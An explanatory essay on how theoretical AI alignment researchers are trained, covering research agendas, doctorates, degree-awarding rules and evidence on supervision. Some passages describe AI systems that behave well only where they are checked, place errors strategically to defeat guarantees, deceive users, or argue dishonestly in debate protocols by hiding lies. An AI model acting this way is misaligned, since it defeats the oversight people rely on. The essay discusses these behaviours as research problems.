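# Training theoretical AI alignment researchers: doctorates, fellowships and mentorship programmes

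## What alignment theorists do and how they are trained

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people intend them to. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the concern to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that builders should be quite sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Alignment is one part of AI safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors, also includes risk assessment, the control of systems after deployment and society's resilience to failures and misuse among the field's research priorities.

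Researchers use the word "alignment" in different ways. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes one usage in which a system is aligned when it reliably does the tasks its users give it, which makes alignment a matter of competence. In another, a language model is aligned once further training has brought its observable behaviour into line with what users or developers want. Alignment theorists usually have in mind a harder case, a system that behaves well wherever its designers can check it but may not where they cannot.

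Theoretical alignment research mainly produces definitions, theorems and formal arguments. Theorists start from assumptions and work out what must be true of any system that meets them, whereas experimental researchers, who are far more numerous, train existing models, prompt them or inspect their internal activity, and report what happened. One goal of theoretical work is an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a training procedure brings the chance of unsafe behaviour down to a tolerable level once quantities such as training time and data are large enough. Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026 by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government body) and the research group Timaeus, hopes to prove such guarantees. Proofs of this kind exist for some reinforcement-learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution's founders do not expect to supply them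 for neural networks. They plan instead to prove theorems under assumptions about training that real systems may not strictly satisfy.

So theory needs experiments. UK AISI expects asymptotic guarantees to be part of the case that a system is safe, and it runs experiments to check whether its theory applies to real models. But theorists also raise problems that a test score would hide. Standard learning theory treats a learner's rare errors as random. A sufficiently advanced model might choose where to make its errors, in which case a proof that allows one error in a thousand gives much less assurance than it appears to.

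### Four agendas and their mathematics

Theorists tend to work within agendas, long-running programmes with their own open problems. Most of the work below is mathematics-heavy, meaning that a newcomer needs graduate-level mathematics before contributing a result, though the mathematics differs a good deal between agendas.

Agent foundations studies what an agent is, and how one could reason and choose well when it is a finite part of the world it reasons about. It uses logic, decision theory and probability. For example, someone who has not computed the fiftieth digit of π can sensibly bet on it at nine to one. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this uncertainty, because the digit follows from the definition of π and the theory assumes that an agent already knows everything its beliefs imply. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) singles out a theory by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues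 as an impressive model of reasoners who lack that omniscience. Garrabrant's theory also avoids some obstacles, stemming from Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that an agent faces when reasoning about an improved version of itself. The reading is broad, and the references in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a primary text of the agenda, range from a note on the Turing jump, a notion from mathematical logic, to a management-science paper on why decision-makers are so often disappointed.

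Work in agent foundations is hard to grade because nobody has settled what its basic objects are, so a proof can be correct and still be about the wrong thing. *My research agenda in agent foundations* treats confusion as normal in a field that still lacks a paradigm. The essay *Agent foundations* classes the subject as neither mathematics, where researchers may choose any axioms and need not match the world, nor science, where they have observations to explain.

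Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims to develop a mathematical theory of agents that are approximately rational and have limited computing power. It draws on computational learning theory, which studies how much data and computation a learner needs, and on algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The classic ideal in this area, Solomonoff induction, considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to shorter programs, but no computer can run it. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* poses the open problem of finding a replacement that keeps the preference for simplicity but lets an agent compute its best plan in time polynomial in the length of the description. The work requires a strong mathematical background. MATS's *Agent Foundations*, a 2024 call for applicants to a mentored fellowship with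 Kosoy, lists general topology, functional analysis, probability and the theory of computation as expected background.

Singular learning theory applies algebraic geometry to Bayesian statistics. Sumio Watanabe developed it for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give exactly the same predictions. In a textbook statistical model with *d* parameters, the Bayesian penalty for complexity grows like (*d*/2) log *n*, where *n* is the number of data points. This formula fails when the best parameters form a set with crossings and cusps instead of a single isolated point. Watanabe used resolution of singularities, a technique from algebraic geometry, to show that the leading penalty is then λ log *n*, where the learning coefficient λ depends on the shape of that set and is at most *d*/2. A large network can therefore be a much simpler model than its parameter count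 suggests. Alignment researchers hope to track a local version of λ during training to detect when a network changes qualitatively, and UK AISI asks whether such measurements could predict a shift in a model's honesty. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, a conference announcement on a forum for users of the proof assistant Lean, Geoffrey Irving (2025) named Timaeus's algebraic geometry among the areas that needed more experts, including people new to safety.

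Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, enters alignment mainly through debate. Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two AI systems argue over an answer while a person judges. Theorists model the person as an oracle, a black box that answers one small question at a time, and try to prove that an honest debater can win with few calls to it. In early recursive protocols, a dishonest debater could break an easy question into subquestions so hard that the opponent could not find the lie, even knowing that there was one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem for stable arguments, roughly those in which small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not overturn the conclusion.

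*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer protocol for the same class of problems. In its example, an AI called Alice argues that a statistical assumption is sound because most published papers on it agree, and she marks two thirds of them as agreeing. If in fact at most half agree, then at least one sixth of all the papers carry a false mark, and her opponent Bob, picking at random among those she marked, finds a false one with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. Had she claimed only 50 papers out of 99, a single false mark could flip the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Li and colleagues measure that sensitivity by a number ρ, here 4, and show that when the argument runs *d* levels deep, Bob catches a lie with probability at least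 1/ρ^*d*. At three levels he needs on the order of 64 attempts, times a logarithmic factor, while an exhaustive search of 99 subclaims per level would take nearly a million. They also prove a matching lower bound, which means that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better. Theorists who want a substantially better protocol would have to drop that assumption.

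Heuristic explanation is a related approach, pursued mainly at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. Researchers aim to explain a neural network in a formal language. The explanation may be as long as the network and, as ARC's *Competing with sampling* allows, just as incomprehensible to a person, because it is meant for an algorithm that uses it to estimate how the network will behave. The approach is attractive for estimating the risk of rare disasters, which may never turn up in a sample. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimated the average output of a simple kind of network using only its weights. They track cumulants, numbers that describe a distribution and how far it departs from a bell curve, from layer to layer, and handle the nonlinear steps with expansions in Hermite polynomials.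 For a network of width *n* and fixed depth, sampling takes time of order *n*²/ε² to reach error ε, while their best method takes time of order *n*/ε² when ε is small enough. In experiments at width 256, it beat sampling by a factor of over 100 in some cases. But these networks had random weights, and the hard part of the problem is the structure that training puts into a network. The agenda is based on an unproved conjecture, roughly that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason, which UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* offers to complexity theorists as an open problem.

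### The parts of a doctorate

People usually learn mathematics at this level through a doctorate (PhD), a supervised research degree that takes roughly three to seven years and ends in an examined thesis. An admissions committee, or in many countries a single professor, reads transcripts and letters of recommendation and rejects many applicants. People who finish good doctorates were often strong before they enrolled, so some of their later success is a selection effect, meaning that it reflects who was admitted rather than what the doctorate taught them.

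In American-style doctorates, students then take graduate courses. A mathematician might spend a year or two on algebra, analysis and topology, and a computer scientist on algorithms and complexity. Both must pass qualifying examinations to continue. In these examinations, someone other than the supervisor checks the student's grasp of a whole area, including the parts the student would have skipped.

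After that, the student does most of the work with a supervisor (advisor in the US), the academic formally responsible for them. A good supervisor suggests a first problem, meets the student every week or two, reads drafts, says when an approach has failed and later writes letters of recommendation for jobs. The university, a research grant or an outside graduate fellowship pays for tuition and living costs, often in exchange for teaching. Fellow students run the reading groups and are the people most likely to find a gap in a proof. At the end, the student writes up original results as a thesis, examiners question the student on it, and the university awards the degree. Most permanent academic posts require the degree, and employers who cannot follow the thesis themselves can rely on the examiners' judgement.

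The structure of a doctorate varies by country. Americans often enter straight from a bachelor's degree and take five to seven years. British students usually arrive with a master's or a four-year first degree, apply to work with a particular supervisor, begin research almost immediately and finish in three or four years. They have a progress review instead of qualifying examinations, and their final oral examination, the viva, normally includes an examiner from another university. Some British centres for doctoral training begin with taught courses. Continental universities generally require a master's degree, and in Germany, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries many doctoral students are salaried employees for three to five years. An aspiring theorist who lacks background in, say, functional analysis mostly has to learn it alone in a European programme, while an American programme offers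 classes and time for it but takes a couple of years longer.

### Short programmes, and the two abilities a theorist needs

The other route is a short programme, such as a residency, a taught intensive or a mentored fellowship, that lasts weeks or months and doesn't lead to a degree. Nonprofits run many of these, often the same nonprofits that set the research agendas. A mentor guides the trainee, sometimes with little contact. In MATS's 2024 call for applications, Kosoy offered a one-hour group video call each week, a shared online workspace with replies in a day or two, and detailed comments on drafts. Applicants were expected to have already proved difficult original theorems, so this programme, at least, was meant to teach something other than mathematics.

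Theorists need both mathematical depth and judgement about alignment, and one does not bring the other with it.

Mathematical depth is the ability to prove new results in a demanding field and to notice when a proof is wrong. For example, an early version of the debate paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues had an error in its main theorem. The error arose because the definition of stability used conditional probabilities of the subclaims when it should have bounded changes in their marginal probabilities (the probability of each subclaim taken by itself). Lijie Chen of UC Berkeley and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of UT Austin found and fixed the error, joined the paper as co-authors, and later devised the newer protocol with Brown-Cohen. Very few people have the mathematical skill to catch such an error, however enthusiastic they are about AI safety.

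Research judgement, or taste, is the ability to choose problems worth working on and to tell early which approaches will fail. In alignment, it includes knowing which theorems, if proved, would matter for the safety of a real system. Resolution's founders suggest that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, and say that people acquire this tacit knowledge through long experience and intensive mentorship. A doctorate mostly teaches judgement about the supervisor's own subject. A geometer may know which conjecture about singularities is ready to be tackled without having a view on which would help detect a dishonest model.

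One person need not always have both judgement and depth, since somebody with judgement can define a clear problem and hand it to somebody with depth. UK AISI plans to restate gaps in alignment proposals as well-defined subproblems in established fields such as theoretical computer science, and to look for researchers with the right expertise. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at ARC describes its estimation problems as easy to divide among people, with one academic extending the results to transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) and another to Turing machines. He says he cannot yet hand over some other work. Extending the estimates to real-world data currently takes too much background. Working on what a system should be aligned to takes a strong grasp of ARC's methods and a decent knowledge of alignment, and "those two things don't coexist in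 many people at the moment".

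## The power to award degrees, and what nonprofits lack without it

Only an organisation with degree-granting authority, the legal power to confer degrees, can award a doctorate. Universities have this authority, and a few research institutes have acquired it. Without it, ARC could hire a young mathematician, set her problems and correct her proofs for five years, but could not award her a doctorate.

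### Who grants the power

No central body controls higher education in the United States (Hegji, *An Overview of Accreditation of Higher Education in the United States*, 2024). States have the power to authorise colleges because the Tenth Amendment reserves to them the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. Ness and Baser report in *State Authorization Landscape* (2021) that 98 per cent of degree-granting institutions operate under state authority.

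States use this power very differently. Some require only a fee, according to CHEA, an American association concerned with accreditation, while others examine an applicant's programmes and finances in detail. New York is among the stricter states. According to the New York State Education Department's *Authorization and Accreditation*, any degree-granting institution with a physical presence in the state needs authorisation from the Board of Regents, and the department reviews and registers each degree programme separately.

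Accreditation is a separate check on quality, carried out by private organisations. According to the U.S. Department of Education's *Overview of Accreditation in the United States*, students can get federal aid only at institutions accredited by an agency the government recognises. Universities and employers look for accreditation too. An institute might therefore get a state's permission to award doctorates fairly easily, but find that few people take the degrees seriously until it is accredited.

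In Germany, each of the sixteen states has its own law on the right to confer doctorates (*Promotionsrecht*). Leopoldina's *Promotion im Umbruch* (2017), a statement from the national academy of sciences and its partner academies, lists the holders of this right as universities, institutions of equal rank and suitably accredited institutions. A private institute would normally have to become a recognised university first. In Bavaria, Article 109 of the higher-education act (*BayHIG*, online at Gesetze Bayern) requires a private university seeking the right to have a recognisable research profile, professors whose research meets the standard of state universities that award doctorates, and a transparent doctoral procedure. The ministry should also get an expert opinion, usually from the Wissenschaftsrat, the council that advises German governments on science and can recommend granting or extending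 the right.

German states used to bar universities of applied sciences, which concentrate on professional training, from awarding doctorates. Baden-Württemberg passed the first law to change this in 2014, and most other states have followed or plan to. Hesse grants the right one field at a time, for a limited period, and only where the institution has at least 12 professors with a strong research record in that field, according to Wissenschaftsmanagement's *Promotionsrecht für Fachhochschulen in Hessen*. That minimum shows how many senior people one German state thinks a doctoral programme needs, although the rule does not apply to nonprofits.

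### England, step by step

England's regulator, the Office for Students (OfS), grants degree awarding powers under section 42 of the Higher Education and Research Act 2017, and each grant is itself a piece of legislation. The OfS publishes its criteria, waiting times and many of its fees. A research institute that wanted to award PhDs would have to do the following.

1. Train doctoral students under another institution's power. An annex to the Office for Students' *Securing student success*, the regulator's rulebook, asks for more than 30 completed doctorates, awarded through partnerships with UK awarding bodies. Most of the graduates must not be academic staff of the institute, and its completion rates must match those of the sector. (A summary for applicants, the Office for Students' *Degree awarding powers*, has "27 awarded through UK partnerships". The 27 seems to be a footnote number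 that somebody copied as a figure.)

2. Register with the OfS as a higher education provider. The quality assessment costs a flat £28,463, as the Office for Students' *Payment of fees for quality and standards assessments* (2023) confirms. There is also an annual fee, which for a provider with fewer than 25 students was £14,775 in 2025–26, according to Chowen (2026), in *Small HE providers in line for OfS fee cut*.

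3. Deliver higher education in England for three consecutive years, at the level of the degrees it wants to award. Under the Office for Students' *Securing student success*, a newer provider can apply for probationary powers, but these cover taught degrees only.

4. Satisfy the criteria for taught degrees as well. The OfS considers an application for research degrees only from a provider that already holds taught powers or applies for them at the same time. So an institute with no interest in teaching undergraduates still has to show that it can approve courses, use external examiners, hear appeals, deal with complaints and keep student records. It could ask for powers in a single subject, though the OfS expects to grant subject-specific research powers rarely.

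5. Show that it has enough active researchers. Normally at least half of the academic staff should contribute to a learned society, subject association or professional body, with some public output. At least a third should have done research-related work with other institutions in the past three years, such as examining doctorates or collaborating on a project. And at least a third should have recent achievements that the wider academic community recognises as nationally or internationally significant. The Office for Students also looks for a critical mass of research leaders, normally professors.

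6. Apply, pay and wait. By April 2026 the OfS was starting work on new applications 12 to 18 months after it received them, partly because it had paused assessments from December 2024 to August 2025. A full assessment then takes about 78 weeks, according to the Office for Students' *Degree awarding powers*. That makes two and a half to three years from application to decision. The OfS charges for the time its staff and assessors actually spend, and it charges whether or not the application succeeds.

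7. Use the powers for three years and pass another review. Only then does the OfS remove the time limit.

The known fees are small compared with a research organisation's payroll, and would still be small if the government raised them. The Department for Education's *Office for Students' fee charging model* (2026), a consultation that closed in July, proposed charging new applicants the full cost of registration, which the OfS estimates at £68,000 to £105,000. It also proposed charging £4,000 to £15,000 for parts of the degree-powers process that are now free.

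The requirement for 30 doctorates is much harder to meet, because it makes an institute depend for years on a university that may have no reason to help. GuildHE, which represents smaller and specialist institutions, asked the OfS in *Regulation briefing 6* (2023) to review the research-degree criteria so that they recognise good provision instead of keeping people out. It also wanted a "validator of last resort", an awarding body for institutions that could not find a partner.

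### Institutes that acquired the power, and one that did without

The nearest precedent for alignment theory is the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC), a graduate school and research institute for computer science that opened in September 2003. A small private engineering school in Nagoya, endowed by the Toyota Motor Corporation, founded it, according to TTIC's *About Us and Mission Statement*. TTIC is subject to Illinois's rules for degree-granting institutions, and *Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago*, a page on the state careers site Illinois workNet, lists it as a graduate-only school with regional accreditation.

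TTIC has remained very small. It awarded four computer science degrees in 2023, according to Data USA's *Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago*, which also reports an endowment of nearly $205 million and a salary bill of $12.4 million. If TTIC spends 4.5 per cent of its endowment a year, a common rate for American universities, it gets about $9.2 million, which does not cover salaries. Research grants have to make up much of the difference. TTIC is on the campus of the University of Chicago, where its students can take computer science courses and use the library. So even with a carmaker's money, TTIC did not try to provide a whole graduate education by itself.

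The RAND Corporation, a policy research institute in California, opened its graduate school in 1970. Its teachers are mostly RAND researchers, and students pay for part of their education by working on RAND's projects. An alignment nonprofit could copy this more easily than it could raise an endowment, if it had funded projects that beginners could usefully work on. Experimental research is more likely to offer such projects than agent foundations. New York authorized Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a biology institute on Long Island, to award degrees in 1998, and the laboratory took its first doctoral students in 1999. It admits small classes and funds them largely through gifts and training grants. But biologists can give new students a defined part of a laboratory's work from the first month, and both institutes were large and well known long before they awarded degrees.

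The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton shows that a centre for pure theory can do without students. It opened in the 1930s, has employed Einstein, Gödel and von Neumann, and awards no degrees. Most of its visitors already have doctorates, so it can leave training to universities and take people who can work independently. An alignment nonprofit could do the same if universities were training theorists with some knowledge of alignment, but few are.

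Many European institutes train doctoral students whose degrees a university awards. At CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, students are typically employees of the institute. Their supervisor often also holds a university chair, and they defend their theses at that university. The Max Planck institutes in Germany run doctoral schools jointly with universities. The institute provides the research problem, the salary and most of the daily supervision, while the university enrols the student and appoints the examiners.

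### What a nonprofit cannot give its trainees

The most obvious thing that people trained at nonprofits lack is a doctorate. It matters little for many engineering and research jobs at AI companies, where applicants can show code or papers instead, but it matters for academic posts, including postdoctoral ones, and for many research posts at national laboratories. Somebody who learned alignment theory only at a nonprofit will therefore usually be unable to become a professor and supervise doctoral students, however good their work is, which is a serious problem for a field short of supervisors.

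Nonprofits that can't award degrees usually can't sponsor student visas either. According to IHE's *OfS registration*, a provider in England must register with the OfS before it can apply to the Home Office for a licence to sponsor international students. The visa therefore depends on registration rather than the power to award degrees, but a nonprofit that offers only mentored research has little other reason to register. In the United States, a foreigner needs a place at a government-certified school to get the main student visa. A nonprofit can try to sponsor a work visa instead, but this suits an established researcher better than a recent graduate with no research record.

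National studentships mostly go through universities as well. English providers registered as either "Approved" or "Approved (fee cap)" may apply for degree awarding powers. According to the Department for Education, only "Approved (fee cap)" providers, which accept limits on tuition fees, are eligible for grants from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British doctorates. An institute could therefore gain the power to award PhDs but be ineligible for UKRI grants to pay its students. In the US, holders of the National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship must enrol in a graduate degree programme at an accredited institution.

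A nonprofit also has no equivalent of the thesis examination. Many nonprofits send papers to outside experts, but the experts review them as a favour and their disapproval has no formal consequences, whereas an external examiner can refuse to pass a thesis. Alignment theory needs this outside check more than most subjects do, because the people best able to judge work in agent foundations often share the assumptions behind it. An external examiner would not always solve this problem, since the only competent examiner for a thesis on a very small research agenda may be a friend of the supervisor.

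Finally, nonprofits lack a yearly intake of students. University departments advertise places every year, undergraduates know when to apply, and each autumn a new group arrives with several years to learn. Nonprofits usually hire when a grant comes in. Short programmes admit groups at regular intervals, but keep them only briefly. The legal limit on awarding degrees is only part of the obstacle. Any nonprofit could offer to take five beginners every September, but it would have to find several years of salary for each of them and persuade them to spend those years on training that ends without a degree.

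### Could an alignment nonprofit qualify?

Under the OfS criteria, a London nonprofit with 30 researchers would need about 15 of them to be active in a learned society or similar body, ten to have worked recently with other institutions, and ten to have achievements that academics elsewhere recognise. A group working on complexity theory or singular learning theory might manage this, because it can publish in ordinary journals and conferences and collaborate with mathematics departments. A group in agent foundations that publishes mainly on web forums would find it much harder. Either group might lack enough people of professorial standing who have examined doctorates.

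Suppose the nonprofit finds a willing university and 12 of its researchers supervise two students each. If every student finishes in four years, six graduate each year, starting at the end of year four. After eight years the nonprofit has 30 doctorates, one too few to apply. It can apply after year nine and expect a decision around year 12. With 50 researchers and ten graduates a year, it could apply after year seven and expect a decision around year ten. With 20 researchers and three graduates a year, it could not apply until year 14. These figures assume that nobody drops out and that the nonprofit keeps its funding.

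By the time an English nonprofit qualified, it would have spent most of a decade successfully training doctoral students through a partner university. Its students would already be getting degrees, visas and examiners through the partner university. The new power would let the nonprofit choose students and design courses without the partner's permission, but it would also have to run a small university administration. For an organisation of this size, the extra control isn't worth the extra work.

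The American route could be quicker, since TTIC did not have to produce 30 doctorates through another institution before it opened. A nonprofit in a suitable state would still need authorisation, accreditation, secure funding and good applicants willing to risk five or six years on a school without a reputation. If each student's stipend, insurance and expenses cost $70,000 a year, 24 students would cost about $1.7 million annually. Covering that would take an endowment of around $37 million yielding 4.5 per cent, and faculty and administrators would be an additional expense. A rich donor could make this work, particularly next to a university that would open its courses to the students, as the University of Chicago did for TTIC.

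Without such a donor, an alignment nonprofit is better off copying CWI. The nonprofit's researchers can suggest the problem and meet the student every week, and a university can provide the courses, visa, examiners and degree. The arrangement costs little and can begin with one student once a professor agrees to be the formal supervisor.

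## Finding a university supervisor for alignment theory

In mathematics, the choice of doctoral supervisor seems to matter a great deal, though how much is hard to measure. Strong students go to strong departments, so their later success could be a selection effect.

### Evidence from mathematics

Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, got around this problem with a natural experiment. In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law expelling Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the German civil service, which employed most professors. By the end of 1934 German universities had lost 41 of the 224 mathematicians who had the right to lecture. Göttingen lost ten of 17 and Berlin five of 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody. The government dismissed people for their ancestry and politics, regardless of how their students were doing, so Waldinger could compare the change in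 students' results at departments that lost mathematicians with the change at departments that did not.

He studied 690 people who earned mathematics doctorates in Germany between 1923 and 1938, early enough that all had finished their careers. To measure a department's quality, he took each professor's articles in leading journals from 1925 to 1932, added up their later citations, divided the total by the eight years and averaged the results across the department. A professor with two such articles, cited ten and six times, scores 2. The dismissed mathematicians were 18 per cent of the total but accounted for 47 per cent of output on this measure.

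An increase of one standard deviation in a department's quality raised a student's chance of publishing the thesis in a top journal by 13 percentage points (the average was 24 per cent), the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points (average 19 per cent) and lifetime citations by 6.3 (average 11). These are big effects, each more than half the average. In the raw figures, 25 per cent of students from the top ten departments became professors, compared with 12 per cent of the others. The dismissals make it hard to believe that admissions alone explain this gap.

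However, the study measures departments, and a student at Göttingen in 1934 had lost lecturers and seminars as well as, perhaps, a supervisor. Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) addresses supervision more directly, reporting that the dismissals did the most damage to the careers of students whose own supervisors were highly cited. German students often changed university (once on average in the sample), so some strong students may also have avoided the damaged departments after 1933, which would exaggerate the effect. Waldinger argues that mathematicians in interwar Germany organised their research much as mathematicians do now, which seems right, but he measures only academic success, and a highly cited thesis can be useless for alignment.

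A companion study of the same dismissals, *Peer Effects in Science*, found that the quality of the local department had no effect on the productivity of professors, who relied on good co-authors wherever they were. Students don't have such a network yet and depend on the people in their department. An experienced mathematician can probably move into alignment by corresponding with a few people online, but a beginner loses much more by working without local colleagues.

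Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010) studied individual mentors in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, using the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of who supervised whom. They took the 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960 and had the most reliable records, and used the number of students each went on to train as their outcome. They compared the real family tree with 1,000 random ones that kept everyone's graduation date and number of students but shuffled who had taught whom.

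Mathematicians whose mentor trained fewer than three students in a whole career trained 37 per cent more students than expected. Among those whose mentor trained ten or more, students from the first third of the mentor's career trained 29 per cent more than expected, and students from the last third trained 31 per cent fewer.

Malmgren and colleagues suggest that busy, famous professors may neglect their later students, but also that ambitious students might seek out such professors early in the professor's career and less ambitious ones later. Their data can't tell these explanations apart. Amaral was less cautious in Northwestern University's account of the work, where he asked whether the effect was "all about innate ability" and answered that mentorship clearly plays a role. In The Scientist's *New scientists, better mentors?*, an outside commentator, Lakoski, doubted that counting students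 captures successful mentoring. This is a fair complaint for most purposes, but alignment theory is short of supervisors, so a mentor whose students go on to train many others is worth more to it than to most fields.

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, used records of tens of thousands of scientists since 1960 and found that protégés did their best work when they broke intellectually from their mentors. The finding is only suggestive, because abler scientists may be more likely to work independently. It is still mildly encouraging for alignment theorists, many of whom will have to learn a subject such as geometry from a supervisor and then apply it to a problem the supervisor has never thought about.

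### Mathematics, alignment or both

Few professors know both the relevant mathematics and the alignment problem, so advice that is good by the standards of a supervisor's own field may not suit the student's project. Suppose a student wants to prove something about how the learning coefficient changes when a neural network begins to deceive its users. An algebraic geometer can check every step of the proof, but may steer the student towards a class of singularities that has a beautiful theory but never occurs in neural networks. A machine-learning professor who works on alignment will see why the question matters, but may miss a gap in the proof, and may suggest measuring the coefficient in some small models first because that would produce a paper quickly.

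Finding a supervisor for alignment theory is harder for British applicants than for American ones. British applicants usually choose a supervisor before they apply, often while at another university and with little idea of which professors would tolerate an unusual topic, whereas American students can look for a supervisor during their first courses.

A mathematician and an alignment researcher can also share the supervision. The alignment researcher can then supervise more students, depending on how much of the guidance the mathematician can provide.

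### Critch's hundred hours

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who has worked on alignment at Berkeley, was getting more requests for guidance than he could handle. He guessed that if a strong new graduate student needs 100 hours of guidance to become a productive alignment researcher, only ten of those hours might have to come from someone in the field, and researchers in computer science, mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other fields could provide the rest. An expert with 100 hours to spare in a year could therefore train one person without help, or ten people who get most of their guidance elsewhere. Critch preferred to train ten. He advised people to go to graduate school, ideally at Berkeley, and offered to help those who got in find an advisor.

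He called this a gross oversimplification, and the hours are far too few for a real doctorate. Over four years, ten hours is about three minutes a week, and 100 hours is about half an hour. But his argument depends on the ratio, so it would be the same with 300 hours and 30.

It also depends on students' ability to filter out incorrect views, which Critch considered critical. A student who gets nine tenths of their guidance from people outside alignment will hear some bad advice about it. For example, a statistician might tell them to treat an advanced model's errors as random.

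Suppose first that the expert notices the damage and repairs it. If a fraction *f* of the 90 outside hours is bad advice, and each bad hour takes the expert *r* hours to undo, then each student needs 10 + 90*fr* hours of expert time. If a fifth of the advice is bad and *r* is 1, each student needs 28 hours, and the expert can train three or four people instead of ten. If half of it is bad, each student needs 55 hours, and the expert can train fewer than two. The advantage disappears completely only when *fr* reaches 1, for example if all the outside advice is bad and *r* is still 1.

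Suppose the expert doesn't notice, and students who can't filter never produce anything useful for alignment. Training ten students still produces more researchers than training one if more than a tenth of them can filter, even if the student trained alone is certain to succeed. So the heuristic works as a way of producing researchers even under quite pessimistic assumptions, but it looks worse for the students. If a fifth of them can filter, two succeed and eight spend years on work that doesn't help alignment, though they may still get a doctorate in mathematics or computer science.

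The ratio must also differ between agendas. One tenth is believable for the complexity theory of debate, where specialists can work on a precise conjecture without much background in alignment. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error in the debate proof because they were good at complexity theory. In agent foundations, where the basic definitions are unsettled, people also disagree about which advice is bad, and a student can't settle the question by experiment. If half the guidance has to come from the field, 100 expert hours will train only two people. Expert hours are also hardest to find in agent foundations. Ryan Kidd, a director of MATS, wrote in a comment on the programme's 2024 post *Talent needs in technical AI safety* that the subfield seemed "particularly bottlenecked by high-quality mentorship", and asked experienced researchers to become mentors.

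Critch himself learned to do research from people outside alignment. In *Deliberate Grad School* he describes going to talks on cognitive science and neuroscience during his mathematics doctorate, and learning from his advisor, Bernd Sturmfels, that passing a rough draft quickly back and forth gets a paper written faster than agonising over each revision. This habit isn't specific to algebra, and a student could learn many similar ones from a supervisor who has never heard of alignment. Critch also thought that doctorates in mathematics, statistics, philosophy and theoretical computer science leave students a lot of free time, provided they can pass the qualifying examinations without too much study.

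### Whether a supervisor would allow new approaches

Free time does little for a student whose supervisor objects to how they spend it. Kidd and two critics argued about this in the comments on the MATS post. One critic, the alignment theorist Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, wanted funders to pay promising young people to think about the core of the problem for three years without a plan and with little evaluation. Kidd replied that this sounded a lot like a more exploratory PhD, and offered to consider funding some. He quoted Adam Gleave's view that a student with a hands-off advisor can work on almost anything for three to five years.

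Benson-Tilsen thought this would work only for students who didn't care what anyone around them thought, including the supervisor funding them. Supervisors gain when their students publish well-received papers and get good jobs, and an attempt at a new foundation for alignment may produce neither for years. He was at least slightly acquainted with about a dozen of the professors listed by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds doctorates in AI existential safety, and guessed that "maybe 1.5ish" of them would happily support a student who was really exploring. He also suspected that the money gives professors a reason to exaggerate how supportive they would be.

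The other critic was a little more generous, and would recommend three or four people on the list if they agreed at the outset that the student was exploring and need publish little or nothing. To this critic, about ten more seemed not obviously terrible, and most of the rest had written nothing to suggest that they knew what the core problems were. Both critics singled out David Krueger, whose laboratory was then at Cambridge, as one of the best on the list, and Benson-Tilsen gave him about 0.7 of the 1.5. The second critic worried that even in Krueger's laboratory a student would be surrounded by people doing something else.

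This commenter could more easily imagine a useful doctorate in mathematics than in machine learning, but expected either to be rare. The commenter argued that machine-learning professors are far from solving the fundamental problems, like Aristotelian physicists waiting for Einstein, so their expertise may not help much. A mathematics department has deep expertise in something relevant and may put less pressure on a student to keep publishing. Benson-Tilsen broadly agreed, and thought that students in logic, probability, philosophy of mind or theoretical linguistics might do related work if they had good taste and a department that welcomed new ideas.

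These numbers are guesses from two people who already believed that most current alignment research misses the point. Benson-Tilsen said he could be wrong and asked for more data. A professor who thinks experiments on language models are the core of alignment would fail his test without being hostile to freedom. Plenty of theory students also don't need the kind of freedom he had in mind. Someone who wants to improve a debate protocol, for example, needs only a supervisor who knows complexity theory and is willing to read about debate.

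But Benson-Tilsen is right about incentives, and a student with an unusual agenda should find out before accepting an offer whether the professor would pass a thesis whose main contribution is a definition. The student can also ask former students, many of whom are easy to find through the Mathematics Genealogy Project, whether they chose their own problems. Benson-Tilsen proposed that funders state in writing that the money is for finding new approaches, and that academic success is a separate goal that the student may pursue or ignore. This would help a student who has a fellowship from such a funder, but someone paid from the professor's grant has less bargaining power.

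### Four university groups and where their students went

Marcus Hutter's group at the Australian National University has probably trained more theorists of general intelligence than any other. Hutter is known for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that uses Solomonoff induction to predict its environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. His doctoral students identified flaws in the theory and ways such an agent could fail. Jan Leike, for example, showed with Hutter that AIXI is optimal only relative to its prior. A badly chosen prior can make it stick to an almost arbitrary policy because it expects something terrible to happen if it deviates.

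Leike went on to DeepMind, led alignment research at OpenAI and joined Anthropic in 2024. Tor Lattimore, who wrote his thesis on the theory of general reinforcement learning, and Tom Everitt, who wrote his on the safety of such agents, both went to DeepMind. Lattimore was first an assistant professor at Indiana University, but none of the three stayed in a university to train the next group. Hutter also joined DeepMind, in 2019.

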